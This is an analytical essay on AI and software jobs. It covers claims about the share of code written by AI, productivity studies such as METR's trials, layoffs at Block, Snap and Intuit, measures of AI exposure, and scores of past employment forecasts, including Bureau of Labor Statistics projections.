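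In the same answer, Amodei said programmers would still have to specify what a program is for, make the main design decisions, fit new code to code others had written, and judge whether a design was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as such tasks remained, but thought it would eventually take over all of them. The 90 percent was a forecast of task automation, and he gave no date for the loss of programmers' jobs.

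He didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant all code, he was wrong by a wide margin. In September 2025, journalists at The Information, a technology news site, asked Claude to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI was generating about 40 percent of all code, but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production. Those figures are only a rough guide because they come from a chatbot's summary of industry surveys. The head of one AI start-up told the journalists that 90 percent was believable for the visible parts of websites and apps, but that the share was much lower for the code running behind them.

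That autumn, Amodei defended a narrower version of the prediction, saying it was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research doubted that it was true even at Anthropic in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*

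Anthropic's later figures support the doubt. *When AI builds itself*, published by the company, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that engineers merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Either the share had fallen from 90 percent in autumn 2025, which is hard to believe, or Amodei was counting something else, perhaps the code of particular teams. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI had written all of his code for more than two months, as Nolan reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (2026).

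Anthropic stated in its October 2026 IPO prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, according to *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026). For Anthropic's own code, Amodei's prediction was right in direction but roughly a year too early.

Other companies report lower shares, except for some very young ones. Microsoft's chief executive put his company's share at 30 percent in April 2025, according to ITPro's *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself*. A year later, the head of Snap, which runs Snapchat, put the share at 65 percent of new code, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) note in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*.

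| Date | Code counted | AI's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025 | A quarter of the start-ups in that season's Y Combinator programme | 95 percent or more | MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East |
| April 2025 | Microsoft's code | 30 percent | ITPro |
| September 2025 | All code that reaches production (Claude's estimate) | 20–25 percent | The Information |
| April 2026 | New code at Snap | 65 percent | Narayanan and Kapoor |
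| May 2026 | Code merged at Anthropic | Over 80 percent | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Code contributions at Anthropic | Over 90 percent | Montoro |

These figures come from different kinds of companies, so they don't form a series. A start-up writes everything from scratch, which suits AI tools, while a company like Microsoft has decades of old code that new code must not break. No one has published a share as precise as Anthropic's for ordinary employers such as banks, hospitals and government agencies.

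### What a share of code measures

AI's share of code can reach 90 percent without anybody writing less code by hand. If an engineer keeps writing 100 lines a day and an agent adds 900, AI has written 90 percent. The company's gain depends on how useful those 900 lines are.

The share of code written by AI also depends on whether one counts all the lines written or only those kept. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, cite a dataset called SWE-chat, which records how open-source developers use coding agents. In it, 44 percent of the code the agents produced ended up in the developers' saved changes. If an agent writes 1,000 lines, and the developer keeps 440 and adds 100 by hand, AI wrote 91 percent of all the lines but 81 percent of the lines in the saved version. The developers volunteered to log their sessions, so the 44 percent may not be typical.

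Anthropic's prospectus gives another reason to treat such figures with care. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024, almost all of them written by hand, would now contribute more than 4,500. If Claude wrote exactly 90 percent of these, she would still write more than 450 herself, over four times as many as before. But the prospectus describes engineers as increasingly directing and reviewing Claude's work instead of writing line by line. For her to write no more than 100 lines, Claude's share would have to be about 98 percent. Either the true share is far above 90 percent, or the two figures count different things. As Montoro points out, the prospectus doesn't define a contribution,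 which could be a single line or a whole set of changes.

One quarter earlier, Anthropic had reported an eightfold increase for the "typical" engineer. Some of the jump from 8 to 45 is probably real, since Anthropic's models improved and its engineers gave the models more to do. But the typical increase and the average increase can be very different. If nine engineers contribute 8 times as much as before and the tenth, who runs dozens of agents at once, contributes 400 times as much, the average is about 47.

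*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, found that agents increased the number of lines written eightfold but the number of releases (versions published for others to use) by only 30 percent. The average release contained about six times as much new code. Some of those releases may have been more ambitious, in which case 30 percent understates the gain. But in the part of the study that looked at mobile apps, people did not use the resulting apps any more than before.

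### Whether developers work faster

Estimates of how much faster AI makes developers vary even more than estimates of the share of code it writes. Amodei described teams at Anthropic and some of its customers as roughly ten times more productive. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the company's newest model as without AI, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research guessed that engineers become less than twice as productive when AI writes 90 percent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

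METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, showed in 2025 that developers' own estimates can be badly wrong. It recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, who supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude models from before the summer of 2025.

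The developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24 percent, and afterwards they thought it had saved 20 percent. The tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI. The confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 percent longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but a 20 percent saving is very unlikely.

In the Copilot experiment of 2022, by contrast, programmers with the tool finished a small web server in less than half the time, but they started from a blank template. METR's developers knew their code extremely well and had high standards for it, so they had less to gain from a tool without that knowledge, and they spent time checking and correcting its suggestions. Neither experiment is a good guide to how much these tools help the average developer at the average company.

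METR repeated the experiment with newer tools from August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first study now took 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the real gains were probably larger, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. 30 to 50 percent of participants had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without it. If those were the tasks where AI helps most, the experiment missed the largest savings. METR considered the data too unreliable for a firm estimate and decided to change the experiment's design.

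National statistics also suggest a modest gain so far. Bessen divided the inflation-adjusted output of the US software industry by the number of developers. Output per developer grew by 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. By 2025, a developer produced about 6 percent more than the earlier trend would have implied. Bessen calls the recent figures only suggestive because the period is so short. The period also includes less than a year of coding agents.

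### Forecasts of lost office jobs

Two months after his forecast about code, Amodei warned in an Axios interview published on 28 May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent in the next one to five years. The forecast therefore runs to May 2030 at the latest, and it covers office work in general, including law, finance and consulting as well as technology.

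Amodei had already given the reasoning behind his unemployment forecast in his March interview. He was 70 or 80 percent confident that within two to four years AI would be able to do any work that people do remotely on a computer, including tasks that take months. Predicting unemployment from that ability also requires assuming that employers will adopt such systems quickly and won't find other work for the people they no longer need.

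By autumn 2025 Amodei was much more reassuring about software jobs. He said that when Claude writes 90 percent of the code, a company usually needs "just as many software engineers" and might need more, because each can accomplish more. This doesn't strictly contradict his warning in May, since a company could employ the same number of engineers and hire fewer beginners. But anyone judging his predictions about software jobs has to choose which statement to use.

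Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, set a closer deadline in a February 2026 interview with the *Financial Times*. He said that most of the tasks in white-collar work done at a computer would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", or between February and August 2027, and named lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff as examples. A *Fortune* headline, listed beside Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026), changed "most of those tasks" to "all white-collar work". Suleyman's original claim is still very strong, but it is about tasks, so high employment in August 2027 would not by itself refute it.

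Both men run businesses that sell AI to employers, and Amodei's company also campaigns for governments to take the risks of AI seriously. Neither gave a method that an outsider could check.

### Employment since coding agents appeared

Bessen reported a record 2.5 million US software developers in February 2026, about 19 percent more than when ChatGPT was released. That percentage depends heavily on one month's count. His figures imply a starting point of roughly 2.1 million, and the household survey's 2025 average was only about 7 percent above that. A monthly count of 2.5 million has a standard error of around 90,000, calculated with the same constants as for graphic designers earlier. New population estimates and the blurred line between programmers and developers add to the uncertainty. The occupation has clearly not shrunk, but 19 percent is near the top of what the data support.

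Crane and Soto's data on coding jobs and Indeed's data on job postings are less favorable, but neither shows a collapse. Postings began to recover in 2025, the year Claude Code came out.

The computer scientist Lemire (2026) found in *The data does not show mass unemployment* that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly to $148,000. His comparison starts before the hiring boom ended, so the share could have risen until 2022 and fallen since.

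Australia's figures are stronger. A federal government study in July 2026 found that employment in software development had grown 25 percent since November 2022, to about 199,000 people, according to Information Age's *Why developer jobs are growing and nobody can get hired* (2026). Australian companies use the same coding agents as American ones but never faced the American tax rule on research costs, which gives some support to the view that local conditions caused part of the US slowdown. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Australia's software industry might have been catching up for other reasons.

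Even in Australia, first jobs are not easy to get despite growth in the total. Andrew Lai, who wrote the article, runs a government-funded centre that helps small businesses adopt AI. He had recently advertised for junior developers and received plenty of applications. Nearly all the applicants said they used AI every day, but very few could show him anything they had built with it. He thinks agents now do the simple coding and early testing that juniors used to learn on, though he also blames budget cuts and interest rates. One employer's experience is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the fall in the number of young developers in US payroll data.

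### Layoffs at Block, Snap and Intuit

In the first half of 2026, three software companies announced large layoffs that executives or journalists linked to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor examined these cases and concluded that AI was not the real cause of any of them.

Block, which makes the payment service Cash App, cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI made smaller teams possible and pointed to improvements in the models in late 2025. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. A data scientist there wrote that the company had forced AI on everyone and that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity". Block offered her a 75 percent raise to stay, which she turned down.

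In April, Snap laid off about 1,000 people. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, gave AI as the main reason and cited the 65 percent figure for new code at the same time. Snap had lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017, and an activist investor had just demanded cost cuts. About 150 of the jobs, in many roles, were in its augmented-reality division. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI had been the cause, the cuts would have fallen on programmers and similar staff across the company.

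Intuit, which sells accounting and tax software, cut 3,000 jobs in May and announced deals with Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time. News reports linked the cuts to the deals, but Intuit's chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company was removing management layers and jobs that consisted mostly of coordination.

Intuit's case is the clearest, because its chief executive could have taken credit for using AI but declined to. Evidence of financial trouble at Block and Snap shows why they wanted to cut costs, but it doesn't rule out that AI influenced how many people they thought they could do without. A company that has to save money may cut 10 percent of its staff if it expects the rest to work as before, and 20 percent if it expects agents to take over some of the work.

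Executives have a reason to exaggerate AI's role, a practice known as AI washing. In one survey Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59 percent of US hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounded better than financial problems. An analyst at the research firm Forrester said that nine out of ten companies preparing supposedly AI-driven layoffs had no AI system ready to do the work.

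In official layoff notices, employers may instead have an incentive not to cite automation. Since March 2025, companies announcing mass layoffs in New York State have had to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" was a reason. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had done so, for 46 of the about 25,000 workers covered by all the notices, or 0.2 percent. As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, a company gains nothing by ticking the box and may attract bad publicity. The notices also cover only one state, include every kind of work, and leave out people whom a company decided not to hire.

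The most informative evidence is probably a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives worldwide. Twenty-one percent had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 39 percent had made small or moderate ones. Only 2 percent had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. Narayanan and Kapoor take the tenfold gap as a sign that executives believe misleading stories about AI.

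That may be right, but the same numbers mean that 60 percent of these executives had cut jobs because of what they thought AI would do. A developer laid off because of a mistaken forecast is still out of work. If the executives were wrong, their companies will have to hire again or produce less, and if they were right but early, the jobs will stay empty. The survey counts executives, not workers, so it doesn't show how many jobs were cut.

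AI can also eliminate software jobs without doing the work itself. Students who get homework help from a chatbot stop paying Chegg, and programmers who ask Claude stop visiting the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Both companies have laid off staff. Narayanan and Kapoor compare these layoffs to those of telegraph operators, who lost their jobs because people stopped sending telegrams.

### The case that AI will not replace engineers

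Narayanan and Kapoor argue that mass layoffs haven't happened and that better AI won't cause them. They divide software work into deciding what to build, executing the decision, and delivering a result that somebody has tested and takes responsibility for. Agents have made execution much faster. But execution was never most of the job, since earlier studies found that developers spend between 9 and 61 percent of their time coding. They think even an agent that instantly wrote perfect code would change little beyond what agents already have.

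The other two parts are hard to automate for different reasons. Deciding what to build means weighing what users need against what the company wants and the law allows. AI will be able to make more of these decisions as it improves, but once every company can delegate a decision to AI, that decision no longer gives any of them an advantage, and people move on to harder ones. Delivery requires someone to be accountable when the software fails. Narayanan and Kapoor think society can keep people in that role through law and professional norms, however capable the agents become.

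To do either job well, engineers have to understand the system, so they can't just accept whatever an agent produces. In the SWE-chat data, 19 percent of developers' requests asked agents to explain existing code, and 13 percent asked them to write new code. Changes that developers accepted without supervising the agent introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of changes people wrote alone. Simon Willison, a well-known programmer, says that supervising agents leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the engineer's job to become more like that of a crane operator, who has to stay in control of the machine that does the lifting.

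Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that lawyers and accountants will make engineers unnecessary by building their own software. People had the same hope for the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, but it never came true, because learning the notation was not the hard part. They expect cheaper software to increase demand so much that the number of engineers may well grow.

The most serious objection is that the evidence comes from a very short period. In spring 2025 Claude could do software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. A year later it could do 12-hour tasks, according to Anthropic, which puts the doubling time at about four months, down from seven. Such figures come from METR's tests, which mainly report the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. If the length kept doubling every four months, it would reach 96 hours, or twelve working days, after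 another year. Employment figures from early 2026 mostly reflect decisions that companies made when agents were much weaker.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that further progress affects only execution. The disagreement depends on this claim, and Anthropic has some evidence against it. Claude's success rate on the company's most open-ended tasks, where even the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, rose from about 26 to 76 percent in the six months to May 2026. An automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past failures of Anthropic's website. Anthropic also collected 129 cases in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models to suggest the next step from the same information. Another copy of Claude judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. By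 September, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

These results concern deciding and checking, the two parts of the work that are supposed to resist automation. They are weaker evidence against that view than they seem, because the human was already known to have chosen badly in all 129 moments, and the reviewer would have missed two thirds of the bugs. Anthropic itself says Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals. But the trend is upward, and Narayanan and Kapoor give no reason why it should stop.

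Their argument from accountability is stronger, but it doesn't establish how many engineers will be accountable. Europa Press reports that Anthropic also wants to keep people in charge of developing its models. A law requiring a qualified engineer to approve every release would guarantee that the occupation survives, but a company could still have one engineer approve the work that ten used to do, unless checking took so long that it still needed all ten. Willison's exhaustion suggests that checking does take a long time at present, though it may take less if AI reviewers become reliable enough for engineers to trust.

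The absence of mass layoffs is weak evidence either way. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that employers adjust to AI by hiring less, because dismissing people is expensive and loses knowledge that the company needs. A company that loses 10 percent of its developers a year and replaces none of them is 27 percent smaller after three years, with no layoffs to report in New York. One would expect slower hiring early on whether AI were going to replace developers or only change which developers companies want.

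If agents are replacing developers, the number of developers should eventually start to fall while software output keeps rising. Up to February 2026, both were rising.

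## How the forecasts scored against the record

In several years of employment data, occupations that Frey and Osborne rated as safe from automation have done better on average than those they rated as risky, but the correlation is weak. Results for newer measures of AI exposure depend heavily on which measure is used. So far, official US projections have been right about the direction of employment change for software developers and computer programmers, but wrong for graphic designers.

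### Frey and Osborne's risk scores, 2019 to 2024

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares Frey and Osborne's scores with employment and pay in the official employer survey. It does the same for newer scores by Tomlinson and colleagues, based on 200,000 conversations with Copilot, Microsoft's general chatbot (not GitHub's coding assistant). An occupation gets a high score if people use Copilot for many of its activities and Copilot completes them successfully and covers a broad share of the work.

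Tomlinson and colleagues listed the 40 occupations with the highest scores and the 40 with the lowest. Broady and her co-authors could match 70 of these 80 to Frey and Osborne's 2013 list, and they sorted those 70 by their risk of automation on that list.

| Risk in 2013 | Occupations | Average change in employment, 2019–24 | Occupations that shrank | Average change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
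| High (70 percent or more) | 36 | −3% | 21 | +26% |
| Moderate (30 to 70 percent) | 18 | −6% | 11 | +21% |
| Low (under 30 percent) | 16 | +8% | 8 | +22% |

The low-risk group did best, as Frey and Osborne would have expected. But half of the low-risk occupations shrank, compared with 58 percent of the high-risk ones, so the score was little help in predicting whether a particular occupation would grow.

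The averages also depend on a few unusual jobs, because they give every occupation the same weight. Among the high-risk occupations, the number of fashion and art models rose by 131 percent, while the number of telemarketers fell by 51 percent. Without the fashion and art models, the high-risk average would be about −6 percent, the same as the moderate group's.

Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, as measured by the Copilot scores, rose 4 percent between 2019 and 2024, while employment in the least exposed fell by about 1 percent. Broady and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped workers in exposed jobs more than it replaced them, at least early on.

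The pandemic explains much of this difference, since the least exposed jobs are mostly physical or in-person and lost almost 10 percent of their employment in 2020 alone. From 2022 to 2024, employment grew nearly 6 percent in the least exposed occupations and about 2 percent in the most exposed, according to the paper's yearly figures. This gap isn't good evidence of harm from AI either, because in-person work was still recovering and half of the survey rounds behind the 2024 estimates took place before ChatGPT's release. The Copilot scores date from 2024, the last year of the employment data, so comparing the two doesn't test a forecast.

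### Creative and computing jobs in the Chicago study

Broady and her co-authors argue that generative AI has overcome the creative obstacle that Frey and Osborne described. They answer Frey and Osborne's example of the subtle joke with a 2024 experiment in which people rated jokes by ChatGPT 3.5 at least as funny as human-written jokes. They also count programming as creative work that AI now does well.

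None of the 70 occupations in the sample is illustrator, graphic designer, software developer or computer programmer. The only one from the official computer and mathematical group is mathematician, a small occupation that shrank by 16 percent. The creative jobs in the sample mostly involve words.

| Occupation | Risk in 2013 | Copilot score | Change in employment, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 4% | 0.45 | +4% |
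| Editors | 6% | 0.37 | −1% |
| Reporters and news analysts | 7% | 0.39 | −6% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | 0.49 | −9% |
| Proofreaders | 84% | 0.38 | −33% |
| Technical writers | 89% | 0.38 | +9% |

Frey and Osborne's scores did fairly well here, except for technical writers. The Copilot scores did worse, since they are the same for proofreaders and technical writers, yet a third of the proofreading jobs disappeared while technical writing grew. Proofreading is close to a single task that software can take over, whereas a technical writer also has to find out from engineers how a product works. A score that averages over tasks can miss this difference.

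### Anthropic's measure of observed exposure

Computer programmers are the most exposed occupation in a study that Anthropic's economists Massenkoff and McCrory published in March 2026. They measured observed exposure with data on the use of Claude. A task counts only if it passes two tests: the ratings in *GPTs are GPTs* must mark it as something a language model could speed up, and Claude's work-related traffic must include it often enough. An occupation's coverage is then

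R = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the estimated share of working time spent on task i. rᵢ is 0 if the task fails either test. Otherwise it ranges from 0.5, if people use Claude only as an assistant, to 1, if they hand over the task completely. Suppose programmers spend half their time on a task that people hand over completely, 30 percent on one where Claude only assists, and 20 percent on tasks that fail a test. The occupation's coverage is 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65, or 65 percent.

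Coverage was 75 percent for programmers and 67 percent for data entry keyers. It was 33 percent across computer and mathematical occupations, although according to the 2023 ratings, language models could help with 94 percent of the work. Thirty percent of US workers had no coverage.

Broady and colleagues cite the 75 percent figure as the share of programming tasks that are "automatable", but it measures use, including assistance. Mouchel and colleagues point out that coverage can also miss real use, because a task rated unsuitable in 2023 scores zero however often people now use Claude for it. They add that Claude itself estimated the time weights. The measure also relies on the 2023 ratings, which are weak on people who draw.

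Anthropic's economists then used the household survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among workers with no measured exposure. The gap between the two groups had hardly changed since ChatGPT's release, and the small increase could be due to chance.

The method can detect a change in unemployment of about one percentage point. It would show a white-collar recession that raised unemployment in the exposed quarter of the workforce from 3 to 6 percent, but it could miss heavy job losses in a single occupation. The household survey counts about 381,000 computer programmers. If all of them lost their jobs, unemployment in the exposed group would rise by only about 0.9 points.

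Young people who never find a first job can also be missing from these figures, because the survey has no previous occupation to record for them. Anthropic's economists therefore looked at how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. The rate at which they entered exposed occupations was 14 percent lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, a barely statistically significant difference. Older workers showed no such fall. This fits the Stanford payroll study, but the young people who didn't enter these occupations may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to college.

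Equitable Growth, a research organisation, describes a tracker called CAIT that shows unemployment benefit claims rising among narrower groups of highly exposed workers: those who were well educated, lived in San Francisco or worked in technology. Its creators warn that other changes in the economy could explain the pattern. The slump in software hiring is an obvious candidate.

### How much depends on the measure

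A ranking based on one company's users partly reflects who those users are. Yin and Ogut (2026) measured this in *Who Uses AI?* by dividing an occupation's share of a platform's conversations by its share of US employment. Computer and mathematical workers hold 3.4 percent of jobs but account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude, a ratio of about 9. Food preparation workers hold 8.8 percent of jobs and account for 0.7 percent of conversations, a ratio of about 0.08.

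Yin and Ogut then ran the same analysis ten times on census data for 2015 to 2024, changing only the exposure measure. In all ten, higher exposure went with slightly lower employment after 2022, but the largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure went with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points using the earliest release of consumer data from Claude, and 0.22 points using the latest. Between those releases, fourteen months apart, 42 percent of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking.

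The choice of data could reverse the result. When Yin and Ogut built the same score from data on Claude's business customers instead of its consumers, higher exposure went with higher employment, though the estimates were not statistically significant. For workers under 25, who are at the centre of the debate about junior jobs, the estimate was positive with Anthropic's measure and negative with Microsoft's.

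Yin and Ogut also adjusted the scores to match the make-up of the US workforce. This reduced the estimated effect on employment by 93 percent with Anthropic's measure, leaving it indistinguishable from zero, and by 42 percent with Microsoft's. Statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries had been among the most exposed occupations, but after the adjustment customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers ranked highest. These are all very large occupations, so the adjusted ranking may be a better guide to how many people AI could affect than to the risk facing any one programmer.

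Sorting conversations into tasks can also make an occupation look more exposed than it is. Yin and Ogut cite research in which more than 15 percent of conversations with ChatGPT were matched to the task of editing written materials, although only 1.6 percent of workers are in occupations that include it. When an accountant asks a chatbot to tidy up an email, the request can be counted as editing and so make editors look more exposed.

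Scores that don't depend on users have weaknesses too. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, asked AI models to rate tasks with no supporting evidence, as researchers often do. When they changed only the setting that controls the randomness of a model's answers, more than 20 percent of tasks received a different rating. When the models also received news reports, research abstracts and facts about each workplace, under 1.6 percent did. Stable ratings can still be wrong, and news reports may exaggerate what AI can do.

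In a later paper, Mouchel and colleagues built a new index from seven models' ratings and compared it with *GPTs are GPTs*. Fewer workers are exposed under the new index than under the old one if tasks that need additional software get half credit, and more are exposed if those tasks get no credit. Two researchers could therefore use the same ratings and disagree about whether exposure has gone up since 2023.

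Some conclusions depend less on the choice of exposure measure. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2025) ran several labour-market analyses with five different measures and considered its findings more credible because they were consistent. This is a useful check, but exposure measures tend to rely on the same job descriptions, so they may not be independent.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts occupations into four groups in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, released in August 2026. According to TechInformed, the bureau combined three estimates of what AI could do with two of how people use it, drawn from Claude and Microsoft Copilot. The most exposed group has 206 occupations, including web developers. The bureau doesn't treat high exposure as a forecast of decline, and its 2024–34 projections had employment of web developers and digital designers growing by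 7 percent, according to Nossi College.

### How the official projections allow for AI

The Bureau of Labor Statistics starts with the size of the labour force and the growth of the whole economy, and then projects employment in about 300 industries and 800 occupations. An occupation grows if the industries that employ it grow, or if those industries use more of it. In simplified form,

E = Σ Nᵢsᵢ

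where Nᵢ is the projected number of jobs in industry i and sᵢ is the occupation's share of them. For example, an industry might have a million jobs, 10 percent of them for developers. If the industry grows by 10 percent while AI reduces the developers' share to 9.5 percent, their number still rises, from 100,000 to 104,500.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes in its *Employment Projections* (2026) that technology and productivity will advance about as fast as in the past. It adjusts for AI only "where there is convincing evidence for a change", because it lacks data on which industries would gain most from faster progress. If productivity rose equally in every industry, the bureau's method would project higher output and the same number of jobs.

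The method also assumes full employment in the final year, so the projections can show jobs moving between occupations but can't show the 10 to 20 percent unemployment that Amodei warned about. The bureau says the projections describe what would happen under its assumptions and are not meant as a forecast, but people choosing a career use them as one.

According to Bureau of Labor Statistics slides, the bureau chose which occupations to study using the 2021 exposure scores by Felten and his co-authors, and later those from *GPTs are GPTs*. Anthropic's economists found that the bureau projected 0.6 percentage points less growth for every additional 10 points of observed exposure. They took this as some support from an independent source, but the two sources are not fully independent because both used the 2023 ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*. Yin and Ogut found that adjusting for who uses Claude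 removes 45 percent of the relationship, and even a strong relationship would show only that two forecasts agree.

In March 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) wrote that over 2023–33 it expected AI to affect mainly jobs whose core tasks generative AI could easily replicate "in its current form". Its published method relied on information available in June 2024, eight months before Claude Code was released. For its 2025–35 projections, the bureau's staff also considered image and video generators and AI agents (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*).

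### Scoring the official projections

The table shows the growth that successive editions projected over ten years.

| Edition | Software developers | Computer programmers | Graphic designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–32 | – | – | +3% |
| 2023–33 | +17.9% | −9.6% | +2% |
| 2024–34 | +16% | −6% | +2% |
| 2025–35 | +10% | – | – |

The bureau has become much less optimistic about software developer jobs. In the 2023–33 edition it expected 1,995,700 of them by 2033. It now expects 1,892,600 by 2035, or 103,100 fewer despite the later date. Projected growth for all computer occupations also fell from 9 to 6 percent between the last two editions, while projected growth for the whole economy stayed at about 3 percent. The bureau's profile of developers mentions AI only as a source of demand, so the reason for the cut is unclear.

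The lower figure fits recent growth better. If the 303,700 jobs in the 2023–33 projection had been added evenly, there would have been about 60,700 more developers by 2025. The bureau's count did rise, as projected, but by 25,700, less than half that number, though growth need not be even over the ten years.

The projected fall in programmers' employment shrank from 9.6 to 6 percent, but the newer projection may still imply fewer jobs. Each edition starts from a new count, so if many jobs have already gone, a smaller percentage fall can lead to a lower number. Programmers' employment in the household survey fell by more than a fifth between early 2023 and 2025. That survey uses a different count from the projections, but the bureau was probably right that employment would fall and underestimated how fast.

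The forecast for graphic designers is the clearest miss so far. The 2022–32 edition projected that their number would rise to 279,800. It fell to 265,900 by 2024, and the bureau then projected a gain of 5,600 jobs, to 271,500, by 2034. In the year to May 2025, the employer survey's count of designers fell by 16,430, almost three times the gain projected for the decade.

A recovery is still possible, and AI may not be the main reason for the fall. *What will the percent change in people employed as designers*, a page on the forecasting website Metaculus, lists a 14 percent drop in the number of merchandise displayers over the same year. They arrange shop windows and store displays, which an image generator can't do. Retailers may have been cutting their spending on all kinds of design.

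The Bureau of Labor Statistics has a reasonable record of projecting whether an occupation will grow or shrink. Its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* found that it was right 78 percent of the time between 2006 and 2016, and the bureau reports the same figure for 2008 to 2018. But someone who always predicted growth would also do well in a decade when most occupations grew, and the test counts a projection of 20 percent growth as correct if the occupation grows by 1 percent. Anthropic's economists think the projections have added little to what extending past trends would show.

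Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, found that the bureau has underestimated the total amount of change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. Technology caused its worst errors. For example, it projected 23 percent growth for data scientists, but their number grew by 553 percent. Because the bureau's method relies on past relationships, it will tend to miss such changes, and its projections for developers could be too low if cheap software creates a lot of new demand, or too high if agents replace them.

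### What employers expected

Employers have overestimated how soon AI would let them cut staff. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32 percent of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year. In 2026 only 14 percent reported that it had, and two thirds reported little or no change.

If the two years' respondents are comparable, more than half of the predictions failed, even if every organisation that reported a cut had expected one. The survey counts organisations, not jobs, and respondents had to judge whether AI caused a cut.

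The 14 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the *Harvard Business Review* survey in which 60 percent of executives said they had cut jobs in anticipation of AI. The wording may explain some of the gap, since a company can cut one team in anticipation of AI while its total headcount stays the same.

The disappointing result has not made employers more cautious. In 2026, 39 percent of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to reduce headcount over the next year, while 43 percent expected little or no change and 10 percent expected an increase. Those expecting cuts may be right this time, because coding agents have improved so much since the earlier forecast, or they may be repeating the same mistake.

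Employers have so far done better at predicting which occupations would grow or shrink. Those surveyed by the World Economic Forum expected the number of graphic designers to fall and the number of software developers to rise by 2030, and US employment in both occupations has since moved in the direction they expected.

### Verdicts

The table covers forecasts with a date or a rough period. It leaves out those of Altman, Welsh, Huang and Goldman Sachs, who set no deadline for their claims about jobs. A forecast is "right" if the event happened in time and "wrong" if the deadline passed without it. This test is crude for the surveys of AI researchers, who gave only an even chance of each event, because one outcome can't show whether a probability was well chosen.

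| Forecast | Claim | Outcome so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | 47 percent of US jobs are at high risk over "perhaps a decade or two" | High-risk jobs did worse on average from 2019 to 2024, but many grew | Too vague to score |
| AI researchers, 2016 | AI writes simple algorithms in readable Python by 2024 | Codex was already writing short Python functions in 2021 | Right |
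| AI researchers, 2016 to 2023 | AI writes a best-selling novel by 2049, later revised to about 2030 | Deadlines still ahead | Too early to say |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI builds a website with a payment system by 2028 | Coding agents can do many software tasks that take a person 12 hours | Right, most likely |
| AI researchers, 2016 and 2023 | AI convincingly imitates a famous singer's new song by 2027 or 2028 | Deadlines still ahead | Too early to say |
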